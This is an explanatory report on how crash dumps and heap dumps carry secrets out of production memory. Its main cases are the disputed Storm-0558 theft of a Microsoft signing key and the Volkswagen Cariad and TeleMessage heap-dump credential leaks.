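# Crash dumps and debugging pipelines as carriers of secrets out of production memory

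## What a crash dump contains and where it goes

A crash dump is a file containing some or all of the memory of a program or machine, which the system saves when the program or machine fails. An engineer opens the file in a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program's state, to find which instruction failed, which functions led to it and what values they were using. The practice dates from the first years of digital computing. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann et al., 2009), Microsoft's account of its crash-collection service, Windows Error Reporting, describes an example from 1951. After a crash, the Whirlwind I computer displayed its memory on a screen, and an automatic camera photographed the screen on microfilm for the programmers to study the next morning.

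A server's memory contains the data it is working with, which can include encryption keys, passwords and customer records. While this data stays in the production environment, the restricted systems that run the live service, that environment's controls protect it. But a dump is an ordinary file, and engineers usually examine it in a debugging environment, which is chosen for convenience and is often on the ordinary corporate network. Moving the dump there takes its data outside the production controls. This raises the questions of how often dumps carry secrets out and whether the organisation would have any record of it. Microsoft at first thought that the Storm-0558 intruders had most probably obtained a signing key, a secret used to sign login tokens, from a crash dump moved in this way. The same questions apply to servers that run AI models, because their memory holds the model weights,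 the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

### Why engineers need dumps

Some faults appear only in production. A race condition, for example, causes a failure only when two operations happen in a certain order, and a test machine with light traffic may never produce that order. An engineer who cannot reproduce the failure has only the evidence it left behind.

Glerum and colleagues report that programmers working on Windows Vista had found and fixed over 100,000 bugs with automated code-checking tools before crash reports from beta versions led them to more than 5,000 others. These are Microsoft's figures for its own service, but they give some idea of how useful crash reports are, because they show that many bugs had survived intensive checking and came to light only on other people's computers.

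To reproduce a bug, a software vendor wants the input that made the program fail. Castro, Costa and Martin note in *Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy* that vendors rarely include this input in bug reports because it may contain private user data. A large dump will often contain the input anyway, since the program was processing it when it crashed.

### Why secrets are in memory

Encryption protects a file on disk, but ordinary software has to decrypt the contents to use them, because the processor operates on plain values. A program that signs login tokens therefore needs its signing key unencrypted in memory at least while it computes each signature, and a busy server will normally load the key at startup and keep it in memory until shutdown. One exception is a hardware security module, a device that uses a key internally and is built not to release it to the host's memory. Another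 is confidential computing, a set of processor features that keeps a program's memory encrypted against the machine's operator.

Secrets also stay in memory after the program has finished with them. *Shredding Your Garbage* (Chow, Pfaff and colleagues, 2005) describes this in terms of data lifetime. The ideal lifetime of a piece of data runs from the program's first write to its last read, while the natural lifetime lasts until something else overwrites the same location. The natural lifetime is usually longer, because a program that releases a block of memory normally just marks it as free and leaves the contents in place. Even reusing the block may not erase them. If a program writes a 20-byte file name into a 256-byte buffer, the other 236 bytes keep their previous contents.

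To measure the effect, Chow and colleagues wrote a program that filled 64 MB of a Linux machine's memory with recognisable 20-byte stamps, released the memory and exited. A Windows version sent 4 MB of stamps through a network connection inside the machine. They installed the programs on three computers in daily use and searched all physical memory once a day. Between 2 and 4 MB of stamps remained immediately after the fill, and between 23 KB and 3 MB remained after 14 days. The machine with the least still held about 7 KB after 28 days. Most of the long-lived data on that machine was in unused gaps in memory belonging to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A dump of the kernel or the whole machine could have captured those gaps, but a dump of a single program would have missed them.

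Programs can also leave many copies of a secret in memory. For *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation*, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues had earlier run complete computers inside a simulator that tagged and tracked every byte derived from a password. In one test, a user submitted a password to an Apache web server running a small Perl script. After the server had finished with the request, the full password was still readable in the kernel's network and pipe buffers, Apache's input and output buffers, and Perl's file buffers. Text strings were a particular problem because high-level code copies them without the programmer noticing. The Mozilla browser, for example, copied a form field just to compare it with another value. When the researchers traced a password typed into a web form, they found dozens of copies in the heap, the area from which a program takes memory as it runs.

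A careful programmer can overwrite a secret after use, but this sometimes fails. Compilers remove instructions that don't affect the program's result, and the same study describes how common compilers deleted the clearing step because nothing would read the buffer again. A program can also crash before it clears the secret. SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in its C coding rules of a program that clears its secret properly at the end, but whose core dump may still contain the secret if it crashes earlier.

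The measurements are two decades old, so the figures aren't a reliable guide to present-day servers. But the cause remains, because the standard C function for releasing memory still isn't guaranteed to clear it.

### Kinds of dump

Dumps differ mainly in how much memory they save. The table gives the usual kinds.

| Kind | What it saves | Usual trigger | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minidump | The call stacks of one program, plus any memory that the settings select | Crash of the program | Small by default; can grow to the size of a full dump |
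| Full process dump (on Linux and Unix, a core dump) | All or most of the memory of one program | Crash of the program, or a request from an engineer | About the program's memory use, before compression |
| Heap dump | The objects that a running program holds in memory | A request, or the program running out of memory | About the total size of the objects |
| Kernel dump | The memory of the kernel and its drivers | Crash of the operating system | Around one-third of physical memory on Windows |
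| Whole-machine dump | All physical memory | Crash of the operating system, if an administrator has chosen this setting | About the size of physical memory |

A basic minidump needs only the call stack, which is the list of functions that a program was in the middle of running, together with their local variables. The name "minidump" can mislead, because it also refers to a file format with many options. According to Microsoft's *MINIDUMP_TYPE enumeration (minidumpapiset.h)*, a programmer can add global variables, the pages of memory that the stacks point to, or all the memory that the program can access. The last option makes the "minidump" a full process dump. Another option leaves out memory that is not essential and so may avoid private data, but Microsoft warns that this is not guaranteed.

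By default, a Linux core dump includes the memory a program allocates for its own working data, whether shared or private, but not pages that mirror a file on disk, according to the Linux manual's *core(5)* page. The dump therefore contains any key that the program has read into a buffer, but normally not a key file that it has only mapped into memory.

Microsoft's *Kernel Memory Dump* gives the one-third figure for kernel dumps and adds that the proportion varies considerably. Windows also offers a small memory dump for system crashes, which Microsoft lists as 64 KB, or 128 KB on 64-bit systems. The user-forum guide *Change BSOD Crash Memory Dump File Type in Windows 11* explains that a whole-machine dump of a computer that hosts virtual machines includes the memory of all of them. One crash can therefore put data from several unrelated systems into one file. Partly for that reason, Windows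 has an "active" dump setting that leaves out the virtual machines' memory.

Operators have a practical reason to prefer the smaller kinds of dump, because a large one lengthens an outage. According to Microsoft's *Varieties of Kernel-Mode Dump Files*, the machine does not restart until it has finished writing the dump. Microsoft's *Generate a kernel or complete crash dump* recommends making a complete dump ideally only when a support engineer explicitly asks for one.

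### A worked example

Suppose a server with 64 GB of memory runs a login service written in Java, whose process uses 8 GB. At startup, the service decrypted a 32-byte signing key, which it keeps in an object on the heap. A minute ago, a customer logged in, and the service checked the password and dropped it. A cache holds the records of several thousand customers. The process then crashes while one of its threads is signing a token. For the heap dump, suppose an engineer requested it shortly before the crash. For the last two rows, suppose the operating system crashed instead of the process.

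| Kind of dump | Signing key | Password | Customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minidump, call stacks only | Only if the signing code had put a copy on the stack | Unlikely | Fragments at most |
| Minidump with the memory to which the stacks point | Probably | Only if it lies on one of those pages | Some |
| Full process dump | Yes | Probably, until something overwrites it | Yes |
| Heap dump | Yes | Only if the tool includes discarded objects | Yes |
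| Kernel dump | Normally no | Possibly, in a network or pipe buffer | Possibly, in the same buffers |
| Whole-machine dump | Yes | Probably | Yes |

These answers are inferences from the documented contents of each dump, and details of the software could change several of them. For instance, if the login service itself decrypts customers' traffic, the kernel's network buffers hold only encrypted data. Even a whole-machine dump can lack a page of memory that the operating system moved to disk before the crash.

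The whole-machine dump would take about 64 GB, the kernel dump about 21 GB on Microsoft's estimate, and the full process dump about 8 GB before compression. Even a 64 KB file has room for 2,048 keys of 32 bytes, so a dump far too small to hold the customer records can still hold the key that lets a thief forge logins.

### From the fault to the ticket

The path to a crash dump starts when a program does something the processor or operating system does not allow, such as reading memory that does not belong to it. Until then, only the program and the machine's administrators can read the program's memory, and a well-run production server records each administrator's login.

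The operating system then captures the memory. On Linux, the kernel either writes the file itself or passes the memory to a helper program. The helper runs with full administrator rights and outside any container, the isolated compartment in which operators often place a service. A crash inside a container can therefore leave its dump on the host machine, where different people may have access. On systems that use systemd, the common Linux service manager, the list of recorded dumps shows the time of each crash, the program, the user account and the signal that ended the process, but not what the memory contained or who later reads the file.

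The system then writes the dump to the local disk. According to ArchWiki's *Core dump*, the systemd helper stores compressed dumps in one directory, where typically only the administrator account can read them directly. Ordinary users can still retrieve dumps of their own programs. Older Linux behaviour is to write the dump to the program's working directory, so that directory's permissions matter. Chow and colleagues cite a file-transfer server on Solaris that left dumps containing passwords in a directory open to anonymous visitors. Windows does not save full local dumps by default. Microsoft's *Collecting User-Mode Dumps* explains that an administrator can turn them on, and that the system then writes them even if the user refuses to send an error report to Microsoft. Neither Linux nor Windows normally logs each time someone reads a dump unless an administrator has set up auditing for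 it.

If error reporting is on, the system next uploads data to a collection server. Windows Error Reporting, as Glerum and colleagues described it in 2009, did this in stages. Most reports consisted only of a label that identified the bug. If programmers needed more, the service asked for a minidump, and after that it could ask for full memory dumps and related files. Users had to consent, though a company could route the reports to its own private server and force its employees' machines to send them. Programmers inside and outside Microsoft had access to the collected data. The service could not find and remove personal information in stack or heap memory, so Microsoft collected as little heap memory as it could and relied on company policy to restrict the use of what it did collect to debugging. A collection server has to record which report arrived and for which bug, but it records which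 engineer opened which dump only if the operator decides to build that feature.

An engineer copies the dump from the collection server to a debugging environment. This is partly habit, but to interpret a minidump the debugger also needs the program's binaries and its symbol files, which translate memory addresses into the names of functions and variables, as Microsoft's *Minidump Files* notes. Companies generally keep these files with the source code and development tools, away from the live servers. Anyone with access to the shared folder or workstation that holds the copy can then read the dump. Production logs may record that the file left, but not who opens a copy on another network.

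A dump may also go into a support ticket, sometimes at another company. Tricerat's *Enabling User Mode Dumps*, instructions from a maker of printing software, is a typical example. The customer sets Windows to save a full-memory dump whenever any program crashes, then reproduces the fault and uploads a ZIP file of the logs and dumps to the ticket. Because the setting applies to the whole system, the ZIP file could also include a dump of an unrelated program that crashed in the meantime. Support staff and anyone else with access to the ticket can then read the attachment. The ticket system will normally record the upload and may record downloads.

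Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has a stricter procedure. The Ubuntu Wiki gives the example of a user whose banking password is in the crash data. It describes a design in which the reporting tool files each crash as a private bug that only an automated processing account can see at first. In *Anonymize user and host name*, a 2008 discussion on Ubuntu's bug tracker, Launchpad, a contributor explained that the system removes core dumps after that account processes them.

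How long a dump survives depends on where the copy is. Linux systems with the usual systemd settings keep local dumps for at least three days before a daily job cleans them up. By default, Windows keeps ten local dumps per folder and then replaces the oldest, so a dump on a server that rarely crashes could remain for years. BugSnag, a commercial crash-reporting service, acknowledges in its documentation page *Automatically captured data* that minidumps may contain sensitive data. It deletes them after processing and keeps a short list of fields such as the stack trace. These rules don't cover copies made elsewhere, so after the production server deletes its dump, the copies on an engineer's workstation and in the ticket remain until somebody deletes them. A key in one of those copies is useful to a thief for as long as the service still accepts it.

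## The Storm-0558 signing key and the crash dump that was not found

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for an espionage-focused hacking group that the company believes operates from China. In May and June 2023, the group read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service, by forging login tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key. The most thorough public investigation is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US government officials and private-sector experts. The Board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. The group got into the mailboxes of the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

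### What the key allowed

When a user logs in to a cloud service, an identity system issues a token that names the user and signs it with a private key. The mail server checks the signature against the matching public key and opens the mailbox if the signature is valid. In a technical analysis published that July, Microsoft (2023) explained that anyone who gets the private key can make tokens that pass this check. An attacker with the key doesn't need the victim's password.

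Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed the work, leaving the key usable. That same year, it stopped replacing consumer signing keys altogether after a major outage linked to its manual replacement procedure. It had no automatic procedure and no system to alert the responsible teams when a key was too old.

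The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. But the mail system's developers relied on a Microsoft library to verify a token's signature, and they wrongly assumed that it also checked whether the key was of the right type. The mail system therefore accepted a consumer key's signature on tokens for business and government mailboxes, which let the group open essentially any Exchange Online account.

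The State Department discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023, its security staff saw anomalies in access to its mail, and the next day an alert they had built, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. It had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The alert used a log of every mailbox access, which Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers with a premium licence. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later imitated the attack and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in this log.

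Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. By 26 June, it had found that the tokens were signed with the 2016 key, although its own identity system had not issued them. Once Microsoft had revoked the key, no legitimate system was signing with it, so every new signature came from the intruders, which made their later attempts easy to trace. The July analysis did not establish how they had obtained the key.

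### The account of 6 September 2023

Microsoft answered in a September blog post, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), which begins by describing two environments. In the production environment, which contained the signing system, employees needed background checks, dedicated accounts and special workstations, and could not use email or browse the web. The corporate environment allowed email and web browsing, which made its users easier to attack. Microsoft's policy was that keys should not leave production.

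According to this account, a process in the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021, and the system saved a crash dump. The dump should not have contained the key, because Microsoft redacts sensitive information from crash dumps before saving or sending them. Microsoft wrote that a race condition had allowed the key to remain in the dump and that its systems then failed to detect it.

In Microsoft's account, its staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to an internet-connected debugging environment on the corporate network, because they believed it contained no keys. Microsoft said this was consistent with its standard debugging processes. Credential scanning in the debugging environment, an automated search of files for keys, passwords and tokens, also missed the key.

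Sometime after April 2021, Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of a Microsoft engineer who had access to the debugging environment. Microsoft had no logs showing that the group copied the dump, which it attributed to its log retention policies. It still called copying the dump "the most probable mechanism" by which the group acquired the key.

Microsoft presented the crash, the key's presence in the dump and the dump's transfer to the debugging environment as findings of its investigation, and expressed doubt only about the theft. It also said it had corrected the race condition and both detection failures, which would have reassured customers that the route was closed. Some press reports, including one in Computer Weekly, also treated the key's presence in the dump and the transfer as established events.

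*Storm-0558 Update*, which the security company Wiz wrote soon after Microsoft's post, praised Microsoft's openness but pointed out that the post gave no date for the transfer or for the takeover of the engineer's account. It also asked whether the group had really acquired the key this way. Because Microsoft had declared its technical investigation finished, Wiz's researchers expected that nobody would ever have a definitive answer.

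### The addendum of 12 March 2024

Six months later, Microsoft put an addendum at the top of the same page and left the original text below it. The most important change was that Microsoft now said it had not found a dump containing the key, after writing in September that it had.

This sentence could mean that Microsoft located the April 2021 dump, searched it and found no key, which would be strong evidence against the September account. It could also mean that Microsoft has no surviving copy of the dump. That would be much weaker evidence, because dumps are often deleted within days or weeks. Neither Microsoft nor the Board specifies which happened.

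Microsoft also revised its account of the race condition. In September, it said the race condition let the key get past redaction. In the addendum, it said the race condition affected only whether the dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the key could be in the dump. If redaction normally removed the key, something else must have made it fail, and the addendum does not explain what. The list of improvements at the foot of the page still includes a fix for a race condition "that allowed the signing key to be present in crash dumps", which contradicts the addendum.

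The transfer also became less certain. Microsoft had described moving the dump as consistent with its standard process. It now said it had meant only that such moves were "not prohibited in the past", and so could have happened. This is not evidence that anyone moved the dump. Microsoft added that its process now forbids taking such material out of production.

The September post described a credential-scanning failure that Microsoft had already corrected. In the addendum, Microsoft acknowledged that continuing investigations had found limitations in the scanning technology, and promised to address them as it discovered them. Such limitations could also cause a search for the key to miss a copy that still exists.

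Despite these changes, Microsoft kept what it called its leading hypothesis, that operational errors had let key material leave the secure signing environment and that the group had then accessed it in a debugging environment through a compromised engineering account. This is broader than the September account because it leaves out the crash dump and the April 2021 date. A crash dump is still the most obvious candidate, but the hypothesis would also cover a key that left production in a log or a test file.

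| Part of the account | 6 September 2023 | 12 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The dump | Microsoft found that a dump from April 2021 contained the key | Microsoft has found no dump containing the key |
| The race condition | It let the key remain in the dump | It affected only whether the dump could leave the signing environment |
| The transfer | Staff moved the dump, consistent with standard process | The rules did not forbid such a move, so it could have happened |
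| Credential scanning | It missed the key; corrected | It has limitations that Microsoft is still discovering |
| The theft | Most probably through the engineer's account; no logs | Leading hypothesis unchanged in outline |

### How the correction came about

In a November 2023 interview, Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had realised soon after publishing the September post that it was wrong. It said it was considering an update but had not decided on one. When the Board asked again in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. On 5 March 2024, it told the Board that an update would come soon, and it published the addendum a week later.

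Early in the review, Microsoft had described the errors as "not material". The Board disagreed, because Microsoft could not know whether it had fixed the problem without knowing how it lost the key. Customers who believed the September post would have assessed their own risks as if the cause were known and fixed. Whether the group had taken other keys or sensitive data also remained unresolved.

The Board's report and the addendum differ somewhat on what Microsoft believed. In the addendum, theft from a debugging environment is still the leading hypothesis. The Board writes that, after finding no evidence of the key in a dump, Microsoft came to consider the crash dump theory no more probable than the others. These statements can both be true if Microsoft still favoured theft from a debugging environment but no longer favoured a crash dump as the way the key got there. But the Board also writes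 that Microsoft did not withdraw the crash dump theory as a likely cause, so the public record doesn't show clearly how much confidence Microsoft had in that theory by March 2024.

### The 46 hypotheses and the intrusion of 2021

The September post described one route for the theft, but Microsoft told the Board that it had drawn up 46 hypotheses and assigned teams to each. The teams were to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. The hypotheses included a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography and an insider who stole the key while Microsoft was creating it. This work was still going on nine months after the discovery of the intrusion.

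The most promising lead was an earlier break-in, which the Board dates to between April and August 2021. Microsoft had completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology company, in April 2020. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an Affirmed engineer, whom the group had targeted for expertise in 5G and advanced networking. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the engineer connected to Microsoft's network from the infected device. The group captured a login token and replayed it to pose as the engineer.

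While inside Microsoft's network, the group read documents in SharePoint, the company's document-sharing service. Microsoft assessed that the group was looking for information about identity systems and about how the company managed Azure, its cloud platform. Microsoft also believes the group gained access to sensitive authentication and identity data. The company had no direct evidence linking this intrusion to the one in 2023, but thought a link likely because this was the only other time Storm-0558 was known to have entered its network.

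That is a weak reason on its own, because the known intrusions are only those that Microsoft detected. Microsoft described the group as knowing its targets' logging policies well, so the group is more likely than most to have avoided detection on another occasion.

After re-examining the 2021 intrusion, Microsoft began searching its whole network for copies of the 2016 key. It had not finished the search when the Board completed its review. As of March 2024, the Board had found no evidence or logs showing that the key was in a crash dump, and no other evidence that anyone had moved it improperly.

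### What supports the hypothesis

The group could probably have reached a debugging environment, because Microsoft reported that the compromised account had access to one and did not withdraw this in the addendum. Microsoft has not said who was allowed access, but the engineer's background suggests that access was fairly wide. If someone who had joined through the purchase of a telecoms company could open dumps from the consumer signing system, many other employees probably could too.

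The dates are also compatible. The crash in the September account happened in April 2021, and the intrusion happened between that month and August. Microsoft had postponed the key's retirement, due in March 2021, so the key could still have been in the signing system's memory when the process crashed. However, the dates are close partly because of how Microsoft searched. Investigators who start from a 2021 intrusion and look for ways a key could have escaped will naturally notice a crash from the same months. A system that ran for years may have crashed at other times too, but without a known intrusion around the same time, investigators would have had little reason to notice those crashes.

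The group also had a long-standing interest in keys and identity systems. Google told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. The Aurora group had tried to find out where companies kept the source code of their login systems, which engineers worked on it and how the companies managed the keys for login cookies. Microsoft also reported that Storm-0558, after breaking into a computer, takes credentials from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins. A group with that skill would probably know how to search a crash dump for a key. But this evidence concerns motive and ability, and the group would have been just as eager to steal the key another way.

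The group's behaviour also favours a leak of some kind over continuing access to Microsoft's keys. The group used a consumer key from 2016 to open enterprise mailboxes, which worked only because of a validation error. If it could have taken any key, an enterprise key would have been a more natural choice. After Microsoft revoked the key, the group tried and failed to make new tokens and turned to phishing, which suggests that it had no second key. This fits a single theft of an old key, which could have escaped in a crash dump or equally in an old backup or another copied file.

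### What is missing

To prove the September account, Microsoft would need evidence for every step in the key's path from the signing system to the group. For each step, the table lists the kind of record that would show it happened and what was publicly known by March 2024.

| Step | Record that would show it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The crashed process had the key in memory | A dump containing the key | Microsoft has found none |
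| The key survived redaction | The same dump, or a test that reproduces the failure | Microsoft considers it possible; the addendum gives no cause |
| Staff moved the dump to the debugging environment | A transfer log, or a copy of the dump found there | Microsoft did not forbid such moves; the Board saw no evidence of one involving the key |
| The group could enter the debugging environment | Sign-in records and the account's permissions | Microsoft reports that the compromised account had access |
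| The group copied the dump | A log of file access or of data leaving the network | Microsoft has no such logs |

Only the group's ability to enter the environment rests on something that Microsoft reported as fact and has not since qualified. The earlier steps are possibilities that Microsoft considers technically feasible. Even their date is uncertain, because the Board writes that Microsoft had only theorised that such a scenario was feasible "in the 2016 timeframe". Microsoft created the key in 2016, five years before the crash. The Board does not explain the phrase, which might refer to the generation of systems that handled the key or to a leak much earlier than the September account assumed.

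A long chain can also seem more convincing than it is. Suppose that, given the 2021 intrusion, four more things had to be true: the crashed process held the key, the key survived redaction, staff moved the dump, and the group found and copied it. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it (a figure invented for illustration), the probability of all four would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. This explanation could still be more likely than any one of the 45 other hypotheses, which would share the remaining 76%, but it would more likely be wrong than right.

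The case is still useful, if limited, evidence about the risk from crash dumps. Microsoft told the Board that a dump could have included key material and that someone could have moved such a dump out of the signing environment. By Microsoft's own account, then, its past controls left this path open, whether or not Storm-0558 used it.

### The rival explanations

An insider could have copied the key at any time from its creation in 2016. Microsoft found no evidence that a malicious insider was involved in the 2023 intrusion and considered it unlikely. But under one hypothesis, an insider stole the key during its creation, seven years before the investigation, and evidence from that time would be even harder to recover than evidence from 2021.

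The group might have broken into the signing system itself. Microsoft told the Board that it had found no breach of the system's perimeter, which counts against a direct theft, but how strongly depends on how far back Microsoft's perimeter records went. The group's failure to make new tokens after June 2023 is only modest evidence against a break-in. Microsoft issued the replacement keys from the more isolated systems it used for enterprise keys, so the change that took away the stolen key could also have closed a route into the old system.

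A quantum computer is a much weaker explanation. A group that could derive private keys from public ones could have derived an enterprise key, and would not have needed the validation error. It could also have attacked the replacement keys instead of turning to phishing, because a service has to publish its public keys so that others can check its tokens.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that the key left the signing environment by mistake, as Microsoft hypothesised, but in something other than the April 2021 crash dump. It could have been in a dump from another crash, a backup or a file that an administrator had copied for testing. Storm-0558 might then have found it during the 2021 intrusion or during one that Microsoft never noticed. Microsoft's network-wide search might have found such a copy, but only if the copy still existed and the scanner could recognise it.

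### Why the logs can neither prove nor disprove it

A log can prove a theft only if it still exists when investigators look for it. If the group took the key during the known 2021 intrusion, about 22 to 26 months passed before Microsoft discovered the forged tokens in June 2023. Microsoft did not say how long it kept logs of the debugging environment. For the mailbox intrusion, the Board refers to a standard retention period of 30 days, which limited what investigators could see even of events in spring 2023. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, about a month before the State Department's report, but the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier.

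Without a complete record of everyone who opened or copied a file in the debugging environment from April 2021 onwards, Microsoft can neither establish nor rule out that the key was stolen there. Such a record would disprove the September explanation if it showed that neither the compromised account nor any other account under the group's control had accessed a dump from the signing system.

This can be put in terms of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that the group took the key from a crash dump in the debugging environment in 2021. A piece of evidence E changes the odds on H by the ratio

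P(E | H) / P(E | not H),

where P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E | not H) is its probability if the hypothesis is false. Let E be the absence of any log of the theft. If the logs from 2021 had expired, Microsoft was certain to find nothing in 2023 whether or not H was true. Both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The empty logs are no reason to believe the hypothesis and no reason to doubt it.

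The failure to find the dump is a different kind of evidence, because copies of a dump can last longer than logs. Suppose that the odds were initially 2 to 1 in favour of H and that, if H were true, there was a 40% chance that a copy of the dump had survived and Microsoft's search would find the key in it. The chance of finding nothing would then be 60% if H were true and 100% if it were false, so finding nothing would lower the odds to 1.2 to 1. If the 40% chance were 90% instead, the odds would fall to 1 to 5. These figures, too, are only illustrative. The real effect depends on how long Microsoft kept dumps, which it has not disclosed, and on how well its scanners worked, which it has acknowledged had limits.

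Short log retention also makes it unclear how long the group had the key. Wiz calculated that if the transfer and the takeover of the engineer's account both happened in about May 2021, the group might have held the key for more than two years before anyone noticed. It could then have forged tokens for services other than email. In CRN's trade press article *Wiz CTO*, Wiz's chief technology officer asked whether anyone could say clearly that the key had not been used in those two years. Microsoft told the Board it was confident that the intrusion had affected only Exchange Online, based on extensive log analysis and on tracking the group directly. This is better evidence for the recent period, for which logs existed, than for 2021 and 2022.

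If the group stole the key in 2021, the delay before its first known use in May 2023 needs explaining. Part of the reason may be that the mail system did not begin to use the shared list of consumer and enterprise keys until 2022, so forged tokens would not have opened enterprise mailboxes in this way before then. Microsoft speculated that the group found the flaw by trial and error. But the key would have worked on consumer accounts from the beginning, and a group interested in officials' personal email had a reason to use it. The group may have done so without leaving any records that survived, waited, or stolen the key later than Microsoft supposes.

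The State Department caught the group because it had paid for the mailbox log and built an alert on it. The Commerce Department, another victim, did not have the premium licence required for that log. Microsoft switched on the extra logging after the discovery, but could not supply the earlier history because it had never collected it. BTW Media's *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure* reports that Microsoft later made the mailbox log available without the premium licence and raised the default retention of standard audit logs from 90 to 180 days. These changes help customers detect intruders in their mail, but 180 days is far too short to investigate a theft two years earlier, and the logs do not record what happens inside Microsoft's debugging environment.

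The Board recommended much longer retention for the providers' own systems. It said cloud companies should log all access to systems that hold signing keys, and keep the logs for as long as a key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires. In some cases, it suggested ten years or more. The two-year minimum might not have been enough for this theft. Wiz gives the key's expiry date as April 2021, although Microsoft's systems accepted it until 2023. A company that counted two years from the expiry date could have deleted the logs in April 2023, two months before the State Department raised the alarm. Counting from the day services stopped accepting the key would have preserved the logs, as would the ten-year period.

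A longer log of the signing system would also have given investigators only part of the answer. Microsoft hypothesized that the key was stolen from the debugging environment, after it had left the signing system. To trace the theft, investigators would have needed records showing that a dump had left production, where each copy went and who opened it. Microsoft had little reason to keep such records for years while it believed that its dumps contained no keys.

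### The state of the question since 2024

Later descriptions of the case are generally more careful. *Microsoft signing key compromise*, an entry in Wiz's collection of cloud incidents, mentions the link to Affirmed Networks and states only that the debugging server "may have contained" the crash dump. BTW Media treats the question of how the group obtained the key as unresolved. Microsoft updated its July 2023 analysis in August 2024, but only to note that it now calls the group Antique Typhoon.

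In searches for this report, the latest explanation from Microsoft of how the group obtained the key was the March 2024 addendum. The searches turned up no statement on this from an official body in 2025 or 2026.

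## Incidents in which a dump or diagnostic file did give up secrets

In the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft found no dump containing the stolen key. In several other incidents since 2023, the people who discovered the leak or the companies affected have identified both the file and the secret. The carmaker Volkswagen and the messaging company TeleMessage left heap dumps open to anyone on the internet, and thieves took login tokens and other credentials from the support systems of technology companies. A 2013 report describes a spy agency intercepting crash reports on their way to Microsoft, but nobody has shown that those crash reports contained a key or a password.

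### Heap dumps open to the internet

Volkswagen and TeleMessage both ran Java services that used Spring Boot, a common framework, and both left its diagnostic component, Actuator, reachable from outside. Actuator gives a service extra web addresses for engineers. One of them, ending in "/heapdump", makes the running program copy its heap into a file and send the file back. An attacker who finds this address can request fresh copies repeatedly, without waiting for a crash.

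The Volkswagen leak happened at Cariad, the group's software unit. Flüpke and Kreil presented the case in *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is") in December 2024 at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Their slides show how one standard tool listed a website's subdomains and another tried common directory names on each, which turned up a working heap-dump address that Cariad had forgotten to switch off. A third tool, "strings", which prints any readable text in a binary file, revealed a client ID and a client secret in the heap dump. These are the equivalent of a username and password for a program that logs in to another program.

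Steevens, writing for the German technology site heise, says these credentials belonged to the Volkswagen group's identity service. He says the dump also contained access data for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud platform where Cariad stored its data. An incident entry by Wiz (2024) describes the AWS credentials as active and stored in plain text.

Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* explains that the AWS keys opened a cloud store of customer data. Flüpke and Kreil found 9.5 TB of status messages there from 807,357 electric cars, including police vehicles in Hamburg. The coordinates were accurate to about 10 centimetres for 468,721 of the cars and to about 10 kilometres for the rest. The store also held more than 600,000 user records with names and email addresses, some with phone numbers and home addresses. Anyone who combined these records with the coordinates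 could see where a named person lived, worked and took their children to school.

A whistleblower revealed the leak, and the Chaos Computer Club told Cariad about it on 26 November 2024. Cariad responded within a day. The data had by then been reachable for several months because of an error made that summer, according to Digital Trends' *Location data for 800,000 cars exposed online for months*. Cariad had to cancel the credentials as well as close the address, because anyone with a copy of the dump could still use them. Flüpke and Kreil say the company at first overlooked one of the compromised passwords.

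Volkswagen maintained that reaching the data took great expertise and a lot of time. SiliconANGLE's *Location data from 800,000 Volkswagen vehicles exposed by cloud misconfiguration* (2024) took this as a sign that criminals might not have managed it. This is weak reassurance, because the tools in the slides are free and widely used, and the magazine Der Spiegel, which reproduced the access itself, thought bored teenagers could have done the same. Techzine reports no evidence that anyone else got in, but notes that the possibility can't be ruled out.

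TeleMessage sells modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp and other messaging apps that send copies of messages to an archive. Its customers include government agencies and financial firms that have to keep records. The company became widely known on 1 May 2025, when a Reuters photographer photographed Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, using its version of Signal. Two days later, an anonymous hacker told the journalist Micah Lee that they had broken into TeleMessage. Lee and Cox (2025) reported in *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked* that the hacker said the break-in took 15 to 20 minutes.

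TeleMessage's archive server was breached through its heap-dump address. *Checking the Scope of CVE-2025-48927* (h0wdy, 2025) explains that a single web request without a password could return a file of about 150 MB. Spring Boot had exposed this address by default only up to version 1.5, from 2017, so TeleMessage was still using a setting that the framework's developers had abandoned years before.

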